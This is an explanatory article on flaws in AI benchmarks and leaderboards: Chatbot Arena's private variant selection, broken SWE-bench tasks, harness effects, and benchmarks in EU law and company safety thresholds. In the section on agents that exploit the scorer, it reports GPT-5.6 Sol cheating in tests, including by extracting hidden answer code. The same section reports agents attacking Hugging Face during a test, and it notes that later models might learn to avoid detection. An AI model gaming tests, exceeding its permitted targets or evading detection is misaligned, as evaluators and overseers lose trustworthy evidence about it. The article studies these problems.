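Netflix never put the whole winning system into service. Its engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico wrote on the company's blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of deploying it. The first annual progress prize, in 2007, had gone to a blend of 107 methods that improved on Cinematch by 8.43 per cent. Netflix adopted two of those methods, after reworking them to handle more than five billion ratings and to take in new ones as they arrived. The contest did not score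 speed or ease of maintenance, so entrants had an incentive to add methods even when each improved accuracy only slightly.

Netflix's business had also changed. It was now streaming films, and could see what people watched and when they stopped. It cared more about choosing which titles to put at the top of the screen than about predicting customers' ratings, and a system that predicts ratings more accurately can still rank films worse. Suppose a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars. One system predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 1, with an RMSE of about 0.45. Another predicts 4, 3 and 2, with an RMSE of 1. The first would win the contest, but it would recommend the 4-star film ahead of the 5-star one.

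Anderson-Cook (2019), in *How to Host a Data Competition*, warns organisers that winning entries may be tuned so closely to the supplied data that they fail on the host's real problem. Netflix's winners did not overfit in the usual sense, since their predictions held up on unseen ratings. But the company had fixed its metric in 2006, for a service that posted discs, and it could hardly change the rules while thousands of teams were competing. Netflix did benefit from the competition, since the two methods from the 2007 entry, which won a $50,000 progress prize, were still part of its recommendation system in 2012.

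## Rankings of language models and AI agents

A request such as planning a holiday or explaining a poem has no stored answer to check a reply against, unlike the customer ratings Netflix could use to check its predictions, and two good replies may be very different. The best-known ranking of language models therefore relies on votes. Other rankings use tasks that a program can check, such as repairing software or playing puzzle games, and their results depend heavily on the quality of the tasks and on the software that runs the test.

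### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

The research organisation LMSYS opened a free website called Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a request, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these votes agreed well with the judgments of experts.

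A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rate players in sports and games. It gives each competitor a single score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one should beat the other. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes the usual scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1:

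chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Suppose that in 200 votes between models A and B, people choose A 110 times, B 70 times and a tie 20 times. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A 120 wins and B 80, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A's lead is then 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B beats a third model, C, by 150 votes to 50, the odds are 3 to 1 and B leads C by about 191 points. Nobody has compared A with C, but the method puts A 261 points ahead and predicts that A would win about 82 per cent of the time. If people later compare them and A wins only 70 per cent of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results exactly, so the software chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

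Adding 100 points to every score would not change any of these predictions, so the scores rank the models but do not show whether any of them is good enough. The "both are bad" votes come closest to showing this, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves them out of its analysis.

Ranking models by a single number also assumes that each model is equally strong on every kind of request. If A is better at programming and C at Russian, their order depends on what visitors ask, which has changed a great deal. Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to nearly 16 per cent in December 2024, and a model that the site had retired by then could not gain or lose from the change.

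### The private variants before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that its experience there prompted the study. The researchers found that some developers were testing many unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels and could choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 such models in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had 10. The conference version adds that one provider, after 27 private tests, published a single model, which ranked second.

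The researchers identified the makers of the anonymous models partly by asking the models, a method TechCrunch says "isn't foolproof". In their published reply, the site's operators disputed many of the paper's claims, but not the figure of 27.

Developers also received very unequal amounts of data. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every request sent to it, so the more often the model appears, the more examples the company collects of what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3 per cent.

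To test whether this data was useful, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same and varied the share of examples from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site. Another language model judged the responses.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
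|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-like requests, but its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, fell slightly. The data might still have made the model a better conversational assistant, which MMLU does not measure.

Part of the advantage may come from repeated requests, since 7.3 per cent of those that Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

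### The best of 27 equal models

Like the engineer who kept the longest-lasting of fifty batteries, a developer that publishes the best of many scores usually publishes a lucky one, even if all the variants are equally good. The typical size of the chance error in a score is its *standard error*. Suppose that 27 equal variants have independent errors that follow a bell curve. The chance that none of the errors exceeds x standard errors is:

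Φ(x)^27

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For x = 2 it is 0.977, and 0.977^27 is about 0.54, so there is a 46 per cent chance that the best variant scores more than two standard errors too high. To get the expected error of the best variant, one weights each possible value by how likely it is to be the highest of the 27, with φ(x) for the height of the curve:

expected error = ∫ x × 27 × φ(x) × Φ(x)^26 dx ≈ 2.0 standard errors

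Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The expected error is about 0.6 standard errors with two variants, 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with fifty.

With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are known, the standard error of a model's win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. That is about 11 points on the Arena scale, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only 53 per cent of votes against an equally good model, but it can be worth several places in the ranking. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

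Real variants are not identical. The researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A developer who publishes the higher of two such scores is probably choosing a version that voters prefer and that also had some luck. The test cannot separate preference from luck without new votes.

### The operators' reply and the later rules

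The operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. They said large laboratories submitted more because they built more. They also said the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than chance would explain. This last point is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer who may publish the higher of two such scores benefits from the chance difference.

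LMArena's strongest objection concerned the size of the gain from private testing. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues had estimated it at about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives a similar figure, about 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each. The gain also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model keeps 1,000 votes from before its release and collects 2,000 afterwards, a third of the original error remains.

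On two other points the sides were partly talking about different things. LMArena said that open models' share of the data was 40.9 per cent, not under 9 per cent as the paper reported. The paper's figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7 per cent for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 per cent. LMArena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the doubled win rate might not carry over to the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models closely matches the site's. However, that match was observed among models that had not been trained for the comparison, and it might not hold for models that had.

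The site is now called Arena, and its rules have changed. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants privately. If a model was tested this way, its score is preliminary until the site has gathered enough new votes after the public release. A developer that wants a score listed before the release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

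These rules address lucky scores better than they address secrecy. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena still shares private test results only with the developer, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts a high score took.

### Faulty and familiar coding tasks

A coding benchmark uses a program to check whether an answer works, so its scores don't depend on voters' unpredictable judgments. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that users reported in twelve open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code and writes a repair. Hidden tests then check that the repair works and has broken nothing else. OpenAI found many defects in the tasks, so it had engineers review 1,699 of them and in 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many developers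 quoted scores on it when they released new models.

In the six months to February 2026, the leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem report had not mentioned. One task required a new function named "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed.

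The engineers found faults in 82 tasks, which were 59.4 per cent of those they examined and 16 per cent of the benchmark. A programmer who repaired every problem correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements might therefore score only about 84 per cent. The leading model was much closer to this limit than its score suggested. The engineers examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, and the remaining 362 tasks may also have had faults.

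OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that some of the tasks had appeared in the models' training data. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a particular setting, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix, or details of it, for at least one task. The problems and fixes had been public for years, so developers could have trained on them unintentionally. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so it is unclear how much contamination raised each model's score.

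OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit. A largely automated review found 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that incomplete repairs passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

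The leading model's score of 80.3 per cent means that it solved 587 tasks, but by the audit's lower count only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The automated review found lenient tests in about 30 tasks, so at least 26 of those passes came from tasks with some other fault, such as a requirement that the instructions left out. The model may have guessed the requirement by luck or good judgment, or it may have known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

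OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so outside confirmation is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent check of the whole set and estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but a task can be solvable and still be broken if its test is too lenient.

### When a benchmark stops separating the leaders

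Scores on a benchmark can also bunch together at the top, which is called *saturation*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 language benchmarks. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error, SE:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the likely error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index (at least 0.7).

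The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on an unusual way of calculating error. Some benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others hundreds of thousands, so to stop the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 90 per cent on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth scores 88, treating it as 20 questions gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points and a saturation index of 0.96, which counts as very high. Using all 400 questions gives a standard error of about 2 points and an index of 0.44, which counts as moderate. When the researchers recalculated with the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same one of five bands. The estimate of nearly half is therefore much less secure than the ranking of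 benchmarks by saturation.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5 per cent were saturated, compared with 42.9 per cent of those under two, although the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping the questions private reduced saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to establish much.

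Gains on SWE-bench Verified had slowed because the tests for many of the remaining tasks rejected correct solutions. Saturation would have been good news if it had meant that the models had mastered the task.

### One model under two harnesses

An AI *agent* works through a task in many steps, so it needs software to pass it information and carry out its actions. This software, called the *harness*, supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses.

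ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. The score reflects how many actions this takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses a deliberately plain harness to test every company's model under the same conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. With a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the old record, the model's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

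The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, under both its standard harness and one that used the maker's own memory features. The games were ones it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
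| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher with the second harness and no reasoning effort than in its best result with the first harness, so the choice of harness affected its score more than reasoning effort did.

Neither score is wrong, but they suit different uses. A firm that will run Astra through OpenAI's software should care more about the second column, because it reflects the performance the firm will get. A comparison of two companies' models needs the same conditions for both, which the standard harness provides, though it may handicap a model designed to keep its reasoning. Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other serves neither purpose. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's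 99.9 per cent with the older model's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent with access to a computer can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, by finding the answer or exploiting a weakness in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as any behaviour that raises the score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking its rules. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

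METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three methods as a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for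 the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR later found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test that checks whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's result is hard to interpret because, as METR warned in its report on the earlier model, later models that misbehaved much less might have learned to avoid detection.

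### What developers changed because of rankings

The best-documented changes are in which models and scores developers show to the public. Meta tested 27 variants privately, and the one that reached second place was not quite the model it released. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites a report that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", and that users were puzzled to find the released model less impressive. Developers also choose which tests to advertise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models by eleven companies in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were used by only one company, and 38.5 per cent appeared in a single announcement. A company can therefore often find a test on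 which its model does well, although some of these benchmarks presumably suit a kind of product that other companies do not make.

Changes inside the models are harder to trace to a ranking. Arena shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models, and Singh and colleagues think it likely that some developers train on them to climb the ranking. Their experiment shows that this would work, but not who did it, and a company might use the same conversations to please its customers. The researchers also noticed that Google and OpenAI overtook each other at the top within days in November 2024, and took this as a sign that both were testing several variants. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A critic quoted by The Decoder complained of small models near the top with "little to no real-world knowledge", but this is one person's experience.

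The cause of cheating in agents is similarly uncertain. METR thinks the model's own tendencies matter, but that task wording and harness instructions can also affect how often agents cheat. Nobody has shown that a developer trained a model to exploit scorers in order to rise in a ranking.

### Private tests, new questions and published harnesses

Keeping a test private makes it harder for its answers to enter the training data, but luck can still affect the scores, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out. The paper proposes correcting the scores and placing models in the same tier when the data cannot separate them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the tasks, and they could find the faults in the SWE-bench tasks only by reading them. The organisers of a private test therefore need somebody independent to check the tasks, preferably before developers start to compete on it.

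New questions make it harder for models to score well by memorising answers or being repeatedly tuned to the same test. Arena gets new questions free from its visitors, though some requests recur. For coding, OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing, because reports and tests from real projects were not written to be self-contained. Writing tasks this way is slower and more expensive than collecting them automatically.

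Organisers can easily publish the harness. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 decided to report both of its harnesses, with labels, and to release the testing software. Changes to a single harness also need a label. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch's harness for the benchmark was "significantly upgraded" in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may not mean a better model.

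Private selection, in which a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best result, is the hardest problem for outsiders to fix. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines published claims when only the developer knows how many variants it tried, and uses the size of the leader's margin to correct them. A large lead is more likely than a small one to survive this correction. The method does not correct for manipulated votes. If developers had to disclose every variant they tested, readers could calculate the effect of luck directly.

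## Benchmark scores in AI law and company safety policy

Lawmakers and companies use test results to decide which AI models need extra precautions. A high score, which every developer wants on a public ranking, can then bring the developer more duties or a later release. The European Union's AI Act and the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic all use test results this way. They don't refer to leaderboard rankings, but they depend partly on tests that may not measure the abilities they are named for.

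### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, places duties on companies that supply *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their products. Companies have further duties if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning it could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety.

Article 51 gives two routes into this class. The first is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which must be shown using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act does not name a benchmark or set a score. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve, and an older model could fall below it without becoming any safer.

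Computing power offers a simpler test. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

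A company can calculate this figure before running any tests, and cannot lower it by coaching the model. But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a more capable model and stay below the threshold.

Under the second route, which covers such cases, the Commission can designate a model itself, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, and the model's size, training data and number of users. The Commission can also change the computing threshold and add to the benchmarks.

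Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires the company to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. The article doesn't set a pass mark either. A Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists benchmarks as one evaluation method, alongside attacks by experts, simulations and trials of how much a model helps people do harm.

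These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on sale before August 2025 comply. Separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, require suppliers to state how accurate their systems are. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

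### Company capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* in a company's safety policy describes something a model could do that would make serious harm much more likely. The company commits to particular safeguards once a model can do it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

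Neither description contains a score. OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. Each test has a preset result that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. Staff can then gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model or studies by outside evaluators. An internal advisory group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

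In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A ranking could not have settled whether Astra had reached the Critical level, because it would have shown only how Astra compared with other models.

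Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) shows how much depends on the wording of a threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model might speed up a skilled team's work on known weapons without enabling new ones. A biology quiz could not show which side of that line a model falls on, so someone has to weigh several kinds of evidence, and at both companies that person works for the firm that sells the model.

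### The steps from a score to a rule

Suppose an official wants companies to add safeguards to any model that would help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computers. The rule requires four steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

| Step | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Help for an unskilled attacker | A clear definition, and reasons to think such attackers would use the help |
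| Metric | Share of 40 simulated break-ins the model completes | Trials showing that unskilled people achieve more with higher-scoring models |
| Threshold | 60 per cent | Signs that serious attacks become much more likely near this score |
| Legal consequence | No release without safeguards | Proof that the safeguards work, at a cost in proportion to the harm |

Forty exercises is a small sample for a legal threshold. A model that would complete 65 per cent of such exercises in the long run has about a one in five chance of scoring below 60 per cent on these 40, in which case the rule would not apply to it. A model with a long-run rate of 55 per cent has about a three in ten chance of reaching the threshold. The official can use more exercises, or require safeguards for any model whose range of likely long-run rates includes 60 per cent. The second option resembles OpenAI's caution over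 Astra in August.

Unlike a leaderboard, the rule can also give developers a reason to seek a low score. A company that wants to avoid the rule can easily get one by giving the model poor tools or only one attempt at each exercise. When OpenAI changed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on a set of puzzle games nearly tripled, so the choice of harness alone could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A rule therefore has to specify the tools, the number of attempts and how much effort testers put into getting the model's best performance.

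If people or other models judge whether an attempt succeeded, the judges have to agree with one another. Raw agreement can mislead. Two judges who each pass nine answers in ten at random will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of the time. Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If two judges agree on 90 per cent of answers when chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, their chance-corrected agreement is only 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 when a score decides whether a company may release a system or has complied with a rule. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban reviewed, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Tests scored by a fixed program also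 have no second judge to compare.

Errors at different stages of testing can also compound. In Caban's example, a test loses 30 per cent of its valid signal when designers write the tasks, 20 per cent of the remainder when software stands in for real users, and 25 per cent of what is then left in judging. The test keeps at most 42 per cent of its valid signal (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and nobody has yet measured all three losses for one benchmark.

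The threshold requires evidence about harm, which benchmarks seldom provide. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Engineers normally assess risk by combining the likelihood of a failure with its severity, but a failure rate on chosen prompts measures neither.

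Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful or toxic content. These made up 0.05 and 0.14 per cent of requests, respectively, in a collection of real conversations. At those rates, the model would answer a harmful request about self-harm roughly once in 91,000 requests of all kinds, and one for hateful content roughly once in 15,000. The second failure would be about six times as frequent, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. For two other categories, the paper's printed results do not follow from its own formula. An official using this method would still have to decide whether one bad answer about self-harm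 is worse than six hateful ones.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of the 78 per cent that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, as with "harmlessness", because people disagree about what it includes. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-life tasks. About 53 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

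More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on material that happened to be available. This can distort a test in ways that are not clear from its name. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle large numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, because corrected agreement between two reviewers coding the same papers averaged 0.52. The review covers published research up to 2024, but not the private tests that companies use to decide on releases.

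Bean and colleagues looked at how researchers built and justified their tests, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at the results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to the format of answers, and compared the models' rankings on the other 48. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, and a bias benchmark should agree less with one for reasoning.

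Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, but a reasoning benchmark's ranking matched a knowledge benchmark's about as closely as it matched another reasoning benchmark's, so the separate labels added little information. Among safety benchmarks labelled as tests of bias, or of whether models refuse harmful requests, rankings were often almost unrelated and sometimes partly reversed. If a regulator required "a bias test" without specifying which one, a company could choose the test that suited its model.

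Sometimes the form of a test affected the rankings more than its subject did. Rankings for racial bias and gender bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. Tests that used another model as the judge also tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure.

The most important case is BBQ, a widely used test of bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. They also found that companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A company could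 therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

Weak agreement could mean that the safety benchmarks are bad, or that bias is several different things and good tests of each rank models differently. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method cannot separate the two explanations. Either one causes trouble for a legal rule, because its drafters have to specify which kind of bias it covers before anyone can choose a test.

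### The 194,955 questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined almost 195,000 questions from six benchmarks and found none on the abilities a model would need to escape human control. They chose the benchmarks for their possible relevance to the AI Act and left out tests of coding and mathematics. The finding is frequently repeated, and Caban reports it as a fact about "the entire public benchmark corpus" rather than these six.

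The researchers used a language model to match each question to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Five tested autonomy, 17 tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 tested the ability to mount cyberattacks. More than 100,000 counted as tests of a tendency to make things up, but most of these came from MMLU, where the researchers treated a wrong answer to a factual question as making something up.

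The total is less impressive than it looks because 115,700 of the questions come from MMLU, whose test has only about 14,000 questions. The larger figure matches MMLU's size if one counts the nearly 100,000 practice questions distributed with the test. The researchers also checked the language model against 597 questions labelled by experts, and the corrected agreement on capabilities was 0.75. That sample probably contained no questions about evading oversight, in which case the check provides little evidence about whether the model would have recognised one.

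Even so, the zeros are believable, because exam questions and tests of common sense are unlikely to cover self-copying. They support the conclusion that a company cannot show it has assessed the risk of losing control of a model by citing scores on these six well-known benchmarks, though people usually draw a broader one. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from groups such as METR, but argue that evidence the public cannot see does not make companies accountable. That objection is more about disclosure than about missing tests.

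Adding questions on the missing subjects would not fill every gap. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only risks already identified and specified. Two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

### Evaluations and the authority of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations borrow the authority of technical standards without the process that justifies it. They use the definition from NIST, the American standards agency, in which a standard is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised body. Standards organisations have procedures for voting, balancing the interests of makers and users, and answering objections.

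In most fields, people agree on a standard first and then evaluate products against it. Abdu and Jacobs say that the order is reversed in AI. A company or laboratory releases a test, often without consulting anyone, and officials and journalists begin to treat it as an agreed measure of safety or fairness. Since nobody has agreed which tests are appropriate, companies can choose among them. Writing a test also makes a company look like an authority on its subject, even for subjects such as child safety or elections, where the people who know most work elsewhere.

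Government language adds to the confusion. In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and evaluations are central to its work. Abdu and Jacobs also cite Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared AI with aeroplanes and cars, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts at its centre. The testimony can also be read more simply as a request for funding, since weak tests are a good reason to fund better ones.

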